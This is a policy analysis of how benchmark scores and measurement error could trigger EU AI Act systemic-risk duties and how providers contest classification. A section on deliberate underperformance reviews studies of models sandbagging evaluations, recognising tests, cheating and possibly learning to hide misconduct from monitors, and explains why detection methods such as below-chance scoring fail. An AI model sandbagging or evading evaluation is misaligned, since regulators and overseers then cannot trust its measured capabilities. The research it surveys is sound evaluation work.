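Companies do not always push for the lowest category. In its system card, OpenAI treats all three GPT-5.6 models as "High" in cybersecurity and in biological and chemical risk, which commits it to extra safeguards. But OpenAI wrote the framework behind these categories and chose the safeguards itself, so this is only limited evidence of how a company would behave if it faced fines.

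### Deliberate underperformance

Sandbagging is deliberate underperformance on a test, whether the developer arranges it or the model does it on its own. According to *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026), earlier research had shown that leading models can follow instructions to do badly on selected tests, and that some models underperform strategically without being told to.

Sandbagging is hard to measure because evaluators may not know how well the model could have done. *Propensities Please* (2026) therefore created an artificial situation in which models answered data-analysis questions after being told that a high score would lead to their modification. An answer counted as sandbagging only if it was wrong and a second model, after reading the full transcript, judged the mistake deliberate. This design avoids treating honest mistakes as sandbagging, but it would miss a model that kept its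 intention out of its written reasoning. The models were also instructed to underperform, so the experiment cannot show how often they would do so on their own.

A regulator would prefer a method of detecting deliberate underperformance that needs only a model's answers. Neuropsychologists have such a method for patients suspected of faking memory loss. On a multiple-choice test, someone who does not know the answers should score near chance, so a much lower score suggests that the person knows the answers and is avoiding them. *Below-Chance Blindness* tried this method on small language models told to underperform, and it did not work. One of them, Llama-3-8B, mostly favoured certain answer positions instead of avoiding the correct answers.

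That pattern might be a warning sign, but a follow-up study, *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026), cautions that a more sophisticated model could imitate both the accuracy and the answer pattern of a weaker one. A score below chance doesn't prove sandbagging either. DeepSeek-R1 scored 7.1% on four-option questions because of a token limit.

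Researchers can test detection methods more rigorously by training models to sandbag. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), one team trained five models, some to underperform under certain conditions and others as decoys with harmless quirks, such as switching languages. A second team had to work out which models were sandbagging and on which tests. The organisers knew the answers, so they could count both missed cases and false accusations. They thought current models probably could not evade even basic monitoring, but warned that such monitoring is fragile.

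METR looked for sandbagging by GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in 81 transcripts that included the model's reasoning. Staff read 30 and used another model to screen the other 51. The screening model flagged seven, which staff reviewed and found to be false alarms. It had earlier caught 79% of artificial examples of sandbagging, so it would probably miss some real ones. METR found no sign that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had held back, but called its evidence weak.

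A model has to recognise a test before it can sandbag selectively. METR expected that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max could recognise METR's tasks as tests relatively easily, but did not measure how often it did so. METR observed substantial reasoning about the test environment in GPT-5.6 Sol.

METR took some comfort from how openly Sol misbehaved, since it suggested that OpenAI's monitoring would catch worse behaviour too. If later models misbehaved much less, METR might become more worried, because those models could have learned to avoid detection. This concern is reasonable, but it means developers would need other evidence to show whether a model with a clean record is honest or hides its misconduct well.

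### What evaluators need to see

METR described its April 2025 evaluation of OpenAI's o3 as "not robust to sandbagging by the model", according to Uuk. METR also reported limited access to information that mattered for interpreting the results. Uuk concludes that METR could not have detected deliberate underperformance without seeing the model's internal reasoning.

Evaluators got more information about GPT-5 a few months later. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), an automated review of the model's reasoning helped METR decide that strategic underperformance was unlikely, and exposed many cases of cheating. OpenAI also answered a checklist of questions about the model.

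Charnock and colleagues divide access into three levels and link each to a phrase in the EU's code of practice, which requires "appropriate" access but does not define the word.

| Level | Access to the model | Information about the model | Suggested use | Phrase in the code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Prompts and outputs (black-box) | Minimal | Minor updates, or models with low systemic risk | "best practice" |
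| AL2 | Some internal data, and fine-tuning on the evaluator's examples (grey-box) | Substantial | Significant jumps in capability | "the state of the art" |
| AL3 | Full view of internal calculations, and custom training methods (white-box) | Comprehensive | Step-changes in capability, or release decisions that depend on the result | "more innovative" processes |

Black-box access can include a helpful-only version of the model and its written reasoning, which help evaluators tell a refusal from a lack of ability. But evaluators can try only a small share of the possible prompts, so the result depends heavily on their skill. Grey-box access allows fine-tuning, which gives a more reliable estimate of the upper limit of the model's abilities. White-box access also lets evaluators examine the model's internal workings for abilities that its answers do not reveal. A regulator that wants to rule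 out sandbagging by a model near a cut-off would probably need at least grey-box access (AL2).

Deeper access creates security risks, because an evaluator could leak trade secrets or misuse a model that lacks safeguards. Charnock and colleagues think developers can probably manage these risks by keeping the model on their own servers and using temporary accounts, activity logs and confidentiality agreements, as companies in other industries do.

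Evaluators also need time. The code considers at least 20 business days appropriate for most evaluations, but outside evaluators had a week or less with Claude Sonnet 4.5. METR had about two weeks for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Eight days in, OpenAI warned that a bug might have affected the version METR was testing and said METR should ideally repeat its tests. METR sent OpenAI a preliminary report two days later.

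Evaluators with good access still depend on what the developer tells them. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, OpenAI assured METR that it had not artificially suppressed the relevant capabilities and had not directly trained the model to hide misaligned reasoning. METR assumed both statements were true but did not verify them. If the second statement were false, reading the model's reasoning would be a much weaker check.

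### Who controls the evidence in a dispute

Outsiders with access to the model could easily check OpenAI's complaint about ARC-AGI-3 by repeating the comparison themselves. OpenAI named two settings and reported results on public games, and ARC Prize publishes its testing software.

A legal dispute over a dangerous capability would usually be harder to check because the developer has the version of the model without safeguards, the model's full reasoning, the training records and the results of its own tests. The developer can also repeat a test many times and submit only the result that helps it. Suppose a model's typical score is 61 and chance moves each run by about three points. If the developer runs the test ten times with identical settings, the lowest score will be about 56 on average. A regulator that sees only that run could easily conclude that its own score was too high, so it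 needs the results of all ten runs, with the settings and transcripts.

Using an outside evaluator does not fully solve the problem. METR tested both GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and GPT-5.6 Sol under confidentiality agreements and needed OpenAI's approval to publish its reports. METR states that it did not change its conclusions in response to OpenAI's reviews. But OpenAI could legally block any conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information, and METR warns readers not to treat the evaluations as robust formal oversight.

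Even when evaluators have deep access, important findings can remain hidden from readers, as in METR's November 2026 report on AI research at Anthropic. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's statement that some of the findings that most informed its conclusions about risk "were redacted". Readers who dispute the conclusions cannot check those findings.

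An outside critic who thinks a score is too low is in the weakest position to contest it. The critic can usually test only the released product, where safeguards may hide the model's abilities and usage limits may prevent enough runs for a clear result. The Commission could use its legal powers to demand access and obtain much of the evidence the critic lacks, but it would first need a reason to doubt the score.

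## Setting a trigger when the score is uncertain

A regulator with a score and a good estimate of its error must still decide whether the duties apply. Suppose a model scores 61 with a standard error of three points, and the cut-off is 60. If the regulator knows nothing else about the model, there is a 63% chance that its true score is 60 or higher. Whether 63% is enough to apply the duties depends on the decision rule, the stated way of turning an uncertain score into a yes or no. Without a stated rule, each side can claim that the uncertainty favours it.

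### Three rules from measurement science

Laboratories face the same problem when they check whether a machine part is too wide or waste water contains too much mercury. A standard reference is OIML's *Evaluation of measurement data* (2012), which the International Organization of Legal Metrology reproduced from a joint committee of measurement bodies. It describes three ways to treat a result near a limit. Applied to an AI trigger, they are:

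- a raw-score rule, under which the regulator acts whenever the score reaches the cut-off
- a proof rule, under which it acts only if it is confident that the model is above the capability threshold
- a precautionary rule, under which it acts unless it is confident that the model is below the threshold

Measurement specialists also call the raw-score rule "shared risk", because both sides bear the consequences of mistakes. For a result very close to the limit, the chance of a mistake is about 50%. A longer test reduces the number of models close enough to the limit for chance to matter, but it does not help a model exactly at the limit. *Finite-Sample Decision Instability in Threshold-Based Process Capability Approval* (2026), a paper on manufacturing, shows that a fixed cut-off accepts such a case about half the time even with a very large sample.

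UKAS's *Decision rules and statements of conformity* (2023), guidance from Britain's accreditation body, explains that the raw-score approach is not a valid decision rule on its own. Laboratories often combine it with a maximum permitted error. An AI regulator could likewise refuse to classify a model on an index score with a standard error above 0.10. A single run of the four JRC tests has a standard error of 0.13 and would exceed this limit, while the prescribed number of runs would only just meet it.

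The proof and precautionary rules add a guard band, a margin between the capability threshold and the score that triggers action. OIML illustrates the proof rule with speeding tickets. If a radar's standard error is 2% of the measured speed, and the police want to be 99.9% sure that a driver exceeded 100 km/h, they should issue tickets only at 107 km/h or above. The precautionary rule puts the margin on the other side of the threshold. According to *Guidelines on Decision Rules and Statements of Conformity* (2019), from the global laboratory accreditation association ILAC, an international standard for machine parts requires a measurement to be inside the limit by about 1.65 standard errors, so a part that only just passes has about a 5% chance of being outside it.

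A guard band makes one kind of mistake rarer and the other more common. Statisticians can estimate how many of each to expect, but OIML treats the choice between them as a business or policy decision. For an AI law, the legislator or the Commission should therefore make that choice, not the staff who run the tests.

### Weighing the two mistakes

Let p be the probability that a model is above the capability threshold, F the cost of a false trigger and M the cost of a missed trigger. If the regulator applies the duties, it is wrong with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost is (1 − p)F. If it does not apply them, the expected cost is pM. Applying the duties is cheaper when:

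(1 − p)F < pM, which is the same as p > F/(F + M)

If the two mistakes are equally harmful, the regulator should act when p is above 50%, which gives the raw-score rule. If a missed trigger is nine times as harmful as a false one, it should act when p is above 10%.

Under the formula, requiring 95% confidence makes sense only if a false trigger is 19 times as bad as a missed one. That may be reasonable for a punishment, but classification under the AI Act mostly brings duties to test a model, secure it and report incidents. It is hard to see why imposing these duties unnecessarily would be 19 times as bad as omitting them when they are needed. Because fines are punishments, a regulator could set a higher standard for them, classifying models under a precautionary rule but fining a provider for failing to notify only when the evidence proves that its model was above the threshold.

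F and M are difficult to estimate. F includes compliance work and any delay to the model's release. M is the harm that the duties would have prevented, which is less than all the harm the model might do. If a provider already tests and guards its model well, the duties add little and M may be small. Brundage and colleagues note that people differ in how much they tolerate unnecessary audits or dangerous systems that escape scrutiny. According to Bommasani and colleagues, stating the policy's aims clearly can guide the design of thresholds, and it would also help officials defend their estimate of M.

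The formula treats every missed trigger as equally harmful. But a model just above the threshold is hardly more dangerous than one just below it, so errors due to chance are probably among the less harmful ones. A broken test can miss a model far above the threshold, which is likely to do much more harm.

### Applying the rules to the JRC index

The following figures use the index that Hobbhahn and colleagues proposed, with a fixed cut-off of 0.99 and the standard error of 0.13 calculated earlier for GPT-4o. Each rule acts at this score:

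score at which the rule acts = 0.99 + z × 0.13

Here z is the number of standard errors that corresponds to the required probability. It is 1.645 for 95%, zero for 50% and −1.28 for 10%.

| Rule | Required probability of being above the threshold | Score at which the rule acts | Models caught (of 33) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof, with 95% confidence | 95% | 1.20 | 7 |
| Raw score | 50% | 0.99 | 9 |
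| Missed trigger costs nine times a false one | 10% | 0.82 | 10 |
| Precaution, unless 95% confident the model is below | 5% | 0.78 | 11 |

Under the proof rule, Qwen2.5-72B and GPT-4o leave the class. A model chosen as borderline can never be proven to exceed the cut-off, so GPT-4o leaves even though its own score set that cut-off. The nine-to-one rule adds Mistral Large, and the stricter precautionary rule also adds GPT-4o mini.

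For models near the cut-off, the formula also gives the cost ratio at which each one enters the class:

| Model | Index score | Probability of being above 0.99 | Enters the class if M is at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 1.108 | 82% | 0.2 × F |
| GPT-4o | 0.993 | 51% | 1.0 × F |
| Mistral Large | 0.942 | 36% | 1.8 × F |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.798 | 7% | 13 × F |
| Nova Pro | 0.739 | 3% | 36 × F |

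Officials who disagree about whether a missed trigger is three times or ten times as bad as a false one would still classify these models the same way, because any ratio between about 2 and 13 selects the same ten models. The exact ratio would matter more for a group of models with closer scores.

These results assume that errors are normally distributed, that the error is about 0.13 for every model near the cut-off, and that the cut-off has no error. They also assume that the regulator knows nothing about a model except its score. Taking the spread of all 33 models' scores into account would change the results little, because the scores vary about 13 times as much as the error.

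Information about a particular model could matter more. Suppose the regulator had expected Mistral Large to score 1.3, with a standard error of 0.3, based on its training compute and its predecessor's results. Combining that expectation with the measured score would raise the probability that the model is above the cut-off from 36% to about 53%, so it would enter the class even if the regulator treated both kinds of misclassification as equally serious. This method is more accurate if the expectation is sound, but two models with the same score could then receive different legal treatment, and a provider could not predict the outcome from its own test. A regulator should probably use such information to choose which models to retest, but not to classify them.

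### Errors that a guard band does not cover

The guard bands above allow only for random error. OIML's method assumes that the laboratory has already corrected all significant known systematic errors. DeepSeek-R1 scored −2.66 because it ran out of tokens, which put it 28 standard errors below the cut-off. A guard band wide enough to catch it would also catch 30 of the other 32 models.

A regulator could add a separate margin to allow for weak elicitation or contamination. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) recommends margins of safety for uncertain estimates of risk and of how well safeguards work. It recommends setting "good, not perfect" thresholds that err on the side of safety, rather than waiting for better data. A margin is sensible when the likely size of the error is roughly known. But changing two settings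 nearly tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games of ARC-AGI-3, and a margin that large would make the cut-off almost meaningless, so it is better to correct the test when the error is that big.

Guard bands also affect how carefully providers test. If the margin depends on the provider's own standard error, providers can benefit from a less precise test under the proof rule. Doubling the error from 0.13 to 0.26 would raise the line from 1.20 to 1.42 and exempt another model, Gemini 1.5 Flash. Under the nine-to-one rule, the same change would lower the line to 0.66 and cover 12 models instead of ten, so providers near the cut-off would have a reason to test more precisely.

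Anti-doping rules avoid this problem by using a fixed margin. According to ILAC, the World Anti-Doping Agency sets the margin, or guard band, at 1.645 times a maximum acceptable error, however precise the individual laboratory is. An AI regulator could likewise set a fixed margin for each version of its test.

No margin of this kind protects against selective reporting. Reporting only the lowest of ten runs on the same questions would understate the score on the JRC index by about 0.15 on average, which is almost the entire guard band of the nine-to-one rule.

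### Requiring several tests to agree

A rule can also reduce false triggers by requiring a model to exceed the cut-offs on two tests. Suppose each test wrongly flags 10% of the models below the threshold and misses 10% of those above it, and the errors are independent. Requiring a model to exceed both cut-offs reduces false triggers to 1% but raises missed triggers to 19%. Requiring it to exceed only one produces 19% false triggers and 1% missed triggers. This choice is therefore as important as the cut-offs, yet Vanschoren's proposal to combine capability and safety benchmarks does not make clear whether a model has to meet one condition or both.

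The JRC proposal's screening steps also set minimum scores on two benchmarks. They can be read as excluding a model that misses either minimum, or only a model that misses both. GPT-4o, which was chosen to mark the start of the class, scored 43.9% on GPQA-diamond, where the minimum is 40%, and 47.6% on MATH-level-5, where it is 45%. If those are its true success rates, it would miss at least one minimum in about one in six single-run tests with new questions. On the stricter reading, it would then leave the process without getting an index score. If it had to miss both minimums to fail, this would happen in fewer than one test in 200. Guard bands below the minimums would reduce the problem on either reading.

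Agreement between tests is also less reassuring when they share a fault. DeepSeek-R1 did badly on all four benchmarks, so requiring two or three low scores before releasing a model would not have helped. Tests with different formats and harnesses would protect better than more tests of the same kind.

### Cheap filters before expensive tests

Heim and Koessler (2024) argue in *Training Compute Thresholds* that training compute is currently the best metric for finding general-purpose models that deserve oversight and further scrutiny. On this view, compute works as a first filter. Its measurement has little random error. Later tests can clear ordinary models that the filter flags, but they cannot recover a capable model that it excluded. If compute misses 10% of the models above the capability threshold and the tests miss 10% of the rest, together they miss 19%.

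The filter should therefore be lower than a threshold that brings the full duties into force. The cost formula supports a lower filter because a false trigger at this stage leads only to more testing. If missing a model is 99 times as bad as an unnecessary retest, the regulator should retest any model with at least a 1% chance of being above the threshold. On the JRC index, 12 models meet that standard, which corresponds to a score of about 0.69. Three of them are below the raw cut-off. At the proposal's suggested limit of $1,000 per benchmark, retesting those three on all four benchmarks would cost at most about $12,000, plus staff time.

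The AI Act also covers highly capable models trained with less compute, so the regulator can use the compute filter to focus its attention without exempting every model below it. But someone still has to look for efficient models below the filter, perhaps by running one inexpensive benchmark on each new release.

### Presumptions and repeated attempts

A law could attach a rebuttable presumption to a benchmark score, as the AI Act does to training compute. A rebuttable presumption is a legal conclusion that stands unless the affected party disproves it, so regulators can act on an imperfect score while the provider can still present better evidence. How much this helps depends on what the provider has to prove.

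Suppose a model scores 1.05 on the index and the provider obtains 0.85 on a second test with new questions. The average is 0.95, which leaves about a 33% chance that the model's true score is above the 0.99 cut-off. The provider succeeds if it only has to show that the true score is more likely below the cut-off than above it. If it has to show with 95% confidence that the true score is below the cut-off, the average of the two scores would have to be below 0.84.

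Retests can also bias the system, because only providers whose models triggered the duties have a reason to request them. A model whose true score is exactly at the cut-off triggers the duties half the time. If its provider may then retest it once, and a low second result is enough to remove the duties, the model remains subject to them only 25% of the time. If the provider may retest it three times, and any one low result is enough, the figure is about 6%. Averaging the original score with one retest gives 37.5%, which is still below half because nobody retests the models that scored just under the cut-off by chance. A regulator could correct this by retesting every model that scores within a set distance of the cut-off, on either side.

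### Duties that increase in steps

With a single cut-off, a tiny difference in scores can make a large legal difference. ILAC describes a rule with four outcomes: pass, conditional pass, conditional fail and fail. Its usual guard band is two standard errors, or 0.26 on the JRC index. The next table shows one possible way to assign duties to these outcomes.

| Index score | Models | Possible duties |
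|---|---|---|
| Above 1.25 | 7 | All systemic-risk duties |
| 0.99 to 1.25 | 2 | Incident reports and full safety tests |
| 0.73 to 0.99 | 3 | A second test |
| Below 0.73 | 21 | Ordinary duties only |

Qwen2.5-72B and GPT-4o would have some additional duties, and Mistral Large, GPT-4o mini and Nova Pro would have to take another test. An error near any of the three lines would have smaller consequences than an error near a single cut-off. But three lines give providers more to dispute, and Nova Pro is only 0.009 above the lowest one. The AI Act has a single systemic-risk class, so adding intermediate duties would probably require amending it.

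Steps would also weaken the incentive to manipulate a score. A provider at 1.00 currently has a strong reason to get its score down to 0.98. If the lower score removed only some of its duties and still led to a second test, the provider would have less reason to try.

### Fixed and relative cut-offs

A fixed cut-off makes planning easier because a provider can compare its score with a published number before release, but a relative cut-off is closer to the Act's definition of high-impact capabilities. Brundage and colleagues suggest a relative test based on time, defining frontier AI as general-purpose models and systems no more than a year behind the state of the art on a broad set of capability benchmarks. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, similarly defines frontier models as those that outperform all others that have been widely deployed for at least 12 months.

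Such definitions update automatically, so officials do not have to choose a new reference model every six months. But they rely on the best score in a group, which tends to be partly due to luck. If five models have equal ability and a standard error of 0.13 on the index, their highest score will be about 0.15 above their true level on average. A cut-off set at that score would be too high, so a new model of the same ability would usually miss it. Averaging the scores of the leading models, or retesting the leader on new questions, would reduce this bias.

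A compromise would be to calculate the cut-off from recent models, publish it in advance and keep it fixed for six months. Providers could then plan releases around a known number, although some might delay a release until a higher cut-off took effect. The regulator could prevent this by applying the cut-off that was in force when training ended.

A relative cut-off is less suitable for specific dangers. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes a related difficulty with marginal risk, the additional risk compared with a chosen baseline. Developers use different baselines, including human performance. If the baseline is what other models already allow, a dangerous ability can stop counting as additional risk as soon as several companies have released models with it.

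### Judgement in place of a number

Expert judgement can account for evidence that a formula leaves out. The Commission already relies on it when designating individual models under the AI Act. The Austrian regulator RTR notes that the evaluation criterion alone covers a model's autonomy, ability to learn new tasks and access to tools. A numerical rule also involves some judgement. In the simplified version of the JRC index, Hobbhahn and colleagues would let the authority weight each benchmark by how important it judges it to be.

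Companies also rely on judgement to apply their own thresholds, and OpenAI has several times acted before it had proof. In February 2026, it treated GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, as "High" in cybersecurity as a precaution. In August, it said it "cannot rule out" that GPT-6 Astra, then unreleased, had reached the higher "Critical" level, and it paused any internal work on the model that did not meet stricter controls. It classified Astra as Critical on 1 September.

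This is the precautionary rule without a numerical threshold. It allowed OpenAI to restrict its work before the final classification, and the pause was easy to reverse. But no test can completely rule out a dangerous capability, so the company must still decide how much doubt it will accept. OpenAI's phrase could describe a 5% chance or a 60% chance. If a regulator used the same wording, providers would have little idea what evidence would resolve the uncertainty.

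In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 had not crossed the company's threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. It also said that, without safeguards, the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. The two statements are compatible if such help falls short of what the threshold requires. A critic who disagreed would have to argue about what the threshold means and how to weigh the evidence, since rerunning one test could not settle either question.

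Judgement is harder to game than a published formula because a provider cannot aim for a score just below the threshold. It is also harder to predict, and a company that applies its own threshold has a commercial interest in the outcome. Gekker, Segal and colleagues argue in *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) that evaluators should settle capability thresholds when they design a test, rather than debate them when the results arrive. Experts looking at the same results should be able to agree on whether the model is above the threshold. Their example is "high-school level" performance, which is less exact than a score but still gives experts something to check.

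The best legal trigger may be a published threshold that decides most cases, with an expert panel that can overrule the result in either direction. The panel would have to give written reasons based on evidence that the score does not reflect, such as a broken test harness or an unusual ability in biology. If it could also reconsider results because of ordinary chance error, every provider just above the threshold would have a reason to ask for an exception, and the threshold would soon be of little use to providers in predicting how the regulator would classify their models.

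## How a developer can contest a classification under AI law

A developer with evidence against a score also needs a procedure that requires someone to consider it. In the EU, providers can contest a model's classification as a systemic-risk model under Article 52 of the AI Act and then in court. A separate regulation covers official tests and fines. No provider seems to have used these routes yet. The official list of systemic-risk models does not appear to be public, nor does any designation or contested case, so it is uncertain how the Commission and the courts will apply these rules.

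In 2026 the Commission classified ChatGPT as a "Very Large Online Search Engine" under the Digital Services Act, rather than under AI law, according to Business Standard's *EU classifies ChatGPT as 'Very Large Online Search Engine' under DSA*. That label depends on having more than 45 million monthly users in the EU, not on what the models behind ChatGPT can do.

The AI Office's early enforcement has concerned conduct more than classification. By October it had sent more than 30 requests for information, according to The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*. It sent the first on 24 August according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, or on 29 August according to Mondaq. The EU is also investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that hacked outside organisations, according to Euronews' *EU’s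 AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026).

### Notifying the Commission

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (July 2025) explain how the Commission interprets the two-week notification duty. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, the guidelines are not legally binding and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission will base its enforcement on the guidelines.

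Under the European Commission's (2025) guidelines, compute is the only trigger for notification until the Commission adopts a delegated act that adds others. A provider must notify if training its model takes more than 10^25 operations. In some cases, a company that modifies a highly capable model using more than a third of the original training compute must also notify. Providers should estimate the total compute before the main training run begins, report it to two significant figures and explain how they calculated it.

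Even this fairly simple measurement is imprecise. Estimates have to be accurate to within 30%, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* (2025), so a provider that estimates 8 × 10^24 operations may have used slightly more than 10^25. Under the guidelines, the provider should also keep monitoring its compute throughout the model's life.

With its notification, the provider can present "sufficiently substantiated arguments" that the model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk "due to its specific characteristics". The notification may be due before training starts, when the provider may have only forecasts, such as extrapolations from smaller models. The guidelines accept forecasts, but if the arguments are rejected and the finished model turns out weaker than expected, the Act gives the provider no clear right to submit the actual results.

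Article 52 lets a provider argue that its model poses no systemic risk "although it meets that requirement". If a future requirement were a benchmark cut-off, the article would have no separate step for a provider who thinks the score is wrong and the model never met the requirement. In the hypothetical case of the score of 61, the developer could decide not to notify the Commission and risk a fine if the Commission disagreed. Notifying and disputing the score at the same time would be much safer.

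### What the provider has to prove

The guidelines allow two kinds of argument. A provider can try to show that its model lacks high-impact capabilities, meaning that it does not match the most advanced models. It can also accept that the model has such capabilities and argue that it still poses no systemic risk. The first argument does not quite fit the wording of Article 52, which refers to models that already meet the capability condition. The Commission reasons that the Act defines systemic risk as specific to high-impact capabilities, so a model without them cannot pose it.

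The provider bears the burden of producing the evidence. The law firm Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) gives the same interpretation of the guidelines. Recital 112 of the Act, which the law firm Hannes Snellman reproduces, supports this approach by presuming that a model above the threshold belongs in the systemic-risk class.

The required strength of the evidence is less clear. The Act requires "sufficiently substantiated" arguments, and under the guidelines it also matters whether they are "manifestly calling into question this presumption". Suppose the regulator's run gives a score of 61 and the developer's gives 58, each with an independent standard error of three points. Their average, 59.5, implies a 59% chance that the true score is below the cut-off of 60. The developer is then more likely to be right than wrong, but a 59% chance is too low to call the presumption manifestly into question.

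If the Commission used the JRC index with a cut-off of 0.99, a provider whose model scored 0.80, as GPT-4o mini did, would have a much better case, because there is about a 93% chance that the model's true score is below the cut-off. Neither the Act nor the guidelines state a required probability. A provider could also object in court that the word "manifestly" does not appear in Article 52 and that the Commission's test is stricter than the law's.

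The Commission considers both a model's benchmark results and how far its training compute exceeds the threshold. It can therefore reach different decisions on two models with the same benchmark score if one used 1.1 × 10^25 operations and the other used ten times as many.

### Benchmark results as a defence

As long as compute is the only numerical trigger for classification, a benchmark score is mostly useful to a provider as evidence that its model should leave the class. A low score helps the provider, so the Commission has to determine whether the score understates the model's capability. A result like DeepSeek-R1's −2.66 on the JRC index would look like overwhelming evidence of low capability unless an official asked why the model had failed to answer so many questions.

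The guidelines ask for actual or forecast benchmark results and strongly advise providers to add other information that bears on capability. Examples include the model's architecture, number of parameters, training data and techniques, expected tool use, and context length (how much text it can handle at once). The list does not mention the harness, the token limit for each answer, the number of runs or the standard error. A careful provider would include these anyway, and the Commission would be wise to ask for them, because without them it cannot tell whether a low score reflects a weak model or a badly run test.

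Martino Lena (2026) argues in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* that providers decide what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing, but nobody compels them to disclose these as decisions. In a classification dispute, stopping early could be enough to produce the low score the provider wants.

### Why safeguards do not count

A provider cannot avoid classification by citing its safeguards. Under the guidelines, a model with high-impact capabilities still poses systemic risks even when its provider has reduced them, and the provider must keep assessing and reducing them. Filters that block dangerous requests can help a provider meet these duties after classification. This is sensible because a provider could otherwise leave the class by adding safeguards and then have no legal duty to maintain them.

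Mitigations are harder to distinguish from characteristics of the model when a safeguard changes what the model knows. Suppose a provider removes virology papers from the training data and the model then does badly on biology tests. The Commission could treat the removal as a mitigation, which does not count, or treat the lack of knowledge as a characteristic of the model, which might count. The guidelines mention data curation among the information that bears on capabilities, which slightly supports the provider's case. But a model can match the most advanced models overall without knowing much virology, so the provider would still have to show that the model poses no systemic risk in other areas, such as cyberattacks.

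### Duties during the dispute

Submitting arguments does not suspend the provider's duties. If the Commission rejects the arguments, the duties apply from the moment the model met the condition. If it accepts them, the duties end only when it informs the provider, not retroactively. Providers therefore cannot delay their duties by filing a weak challenge, but providers of wrongly classified models must do some unnecessary work.

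Before rejecting the arguments, the Commission must send the provider a draft decision and let it respond. The provider also has a right to see its file, subject to confidentiality, and the final decision must give reasons. These rights come from the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, so they do not depend on the non-binding guidelines. Neither Article 52 nor the guidelines set a deadline for the Commission's decision, so a provider could release a successor model before learning the result.

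After the Commission accepts a provider's challenge, the provider must notify it again if the facts change substantially or the information proves seriously incomplete or wrong, and the Commission may then reverse its decision. A later version of the model with better tools might count as a substantial change. The Commission can still designate the model under the broader criteria in Annex XIII.

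### Designation and reassessment

If the Commission designates a model under the Annex XIII criteria, the duties begin when it informs the provider. The Commission can also designate a model whose provider failed to give a required notification. In that case, the duties apply from the moment the model met the condition, and the provider may be fined.

Only a provider whose model the Commission designated under the Annex XIII criteria has an express right to request reassessment after six months. A provider whose arguments the Commission rejected after notification has no such right, although the Commission could presumably reconsider voluntarily. The European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* direct providers to submit notifications and reassessment requests through EU SEND, a secure online platform.

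A request for reassessment must give new reasons "that have arisen since the designation decision", according to the European Commission's published text of Article 52. This wording causes a problem when new evidence shows that the original test was faulty, because the fault itself existed before the decision. Suppose the Commission relies partly on a score of 61 to designate a model, and an audit eight months later finds that the test had 12 wrong answer keys.

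The provider could argue that a reason "arises" when someone can first raise it. The Commission could reply that reassessment concerns whether the model "can still be considered to present systemic risks", which suggests that something about the model or its surroundings must have changed. The guidelines support the Commission's reading because they call for an explanation of why the model "no longer presents" such risks. Under that reading, a provider could cite the release of a far more capable rival model as a reason for reassessment, but could not cite proof that the original score was wrong.

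A narrow reading would leave a known mistake in place, which would be odd, but a broad reading would let a provider save an objection it already knew about and use it six months later. The best reading is probably that a flaw counts as a new reason if the provider could not reasonably have found it before the decision. A lower score on a rerun should not be enough, or providers could repeat the test until they got a lower score by chance. Even if the provider has good reasons, reassessment is at the Commission's discretion, because the Commission must take the request into account but only "may" decide to reassess.

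### Going to court

A provider can ask the EU courts to annul a Commission decision that rejects its arguments or designates its model. Under Article 263 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, it normally has two months from the day it is notified of the decision. A provider that notifies the Commission without submitting arguments may have no decision to challenge, which is another reason to raise any objections at the start.

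The two-month limit for going to court expires before the six-month wait for reassessment ends, so a provider that waits for reassessment loses its chance to challenge the original decision in court. If it discovers a fault in the test after five months, it is too late to sue over the designation, and the Commission may say that the fault already existed when the decision was made. Faults in benchmarks often take longer than five months to emerge, as those in SWE-bench Verified did.

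Judges would not normally rerun the test or choose a cut-off themselves. In complex technical matters, EU courts leave the Commission some room for judgement. But in *Commission v Tetra Laval*, a merger case from 2005, the Court of Justice held that judges must check whether the evidence is accurate, reliable and consistent, and whether it includes all the relevant information. This requirement would help a provider whose model ran out of tokens during the test, because the score would be unreliable evidence of ability. It would help much less if the provider just thought the Commission should have chosen a more capable reference model.

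A court case does not automatically suspend the provider's duties, although judges can order a suspension in urgent cases. A ruling often takes well over a year. By then the model may be obsolete, and the ruling would matter mainly for the provider's next model and any fine.

### Access for official tests

According to the European Commission's *Article 92* page, the AI Office must consult the AI Board, which represents the member states, before the Office or its appointed experts test a model. The test must either check compliance or investigate a model already in the systemic-risk class. Neither purpose is simply to classify a model. The Office could argue that a test done to classify a model checks compliance with the duty to notify, but a provider might reply that the duty has to exist before anyone can check compliance with it.

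Before requesting access to a model, the Office may hold a structured dialogue with the provider about the provider's own testing. This is probably the best time for the provider to explain that its model needs, for example, a longer token limit. Agreeing on a sensible setting then would avoid a later dispute over the score.

The European Commission set out the detailed rules in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), in force since 10 August. The Commission must specify the access it wants and the deadline. It can demand access to the model's weights, its source code and the infrastructure that runs it, as well as the ability to inspect and change the model's state during use. It may ask for every level of access that the provider's own employees have, which could match the white-box access that Charnock and colleagues describe. The provider must also ensure that technical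 constraints do not materially impede the test.

These powers do not guarantee quick access. The New Indian Express reported that the EU took months to test Anthropic's Mythos model after US export control orders, and that an EU official admitted the problem could recur. A classification that depended on an official score could be delayed for the same reason.

### Objecting to an expert

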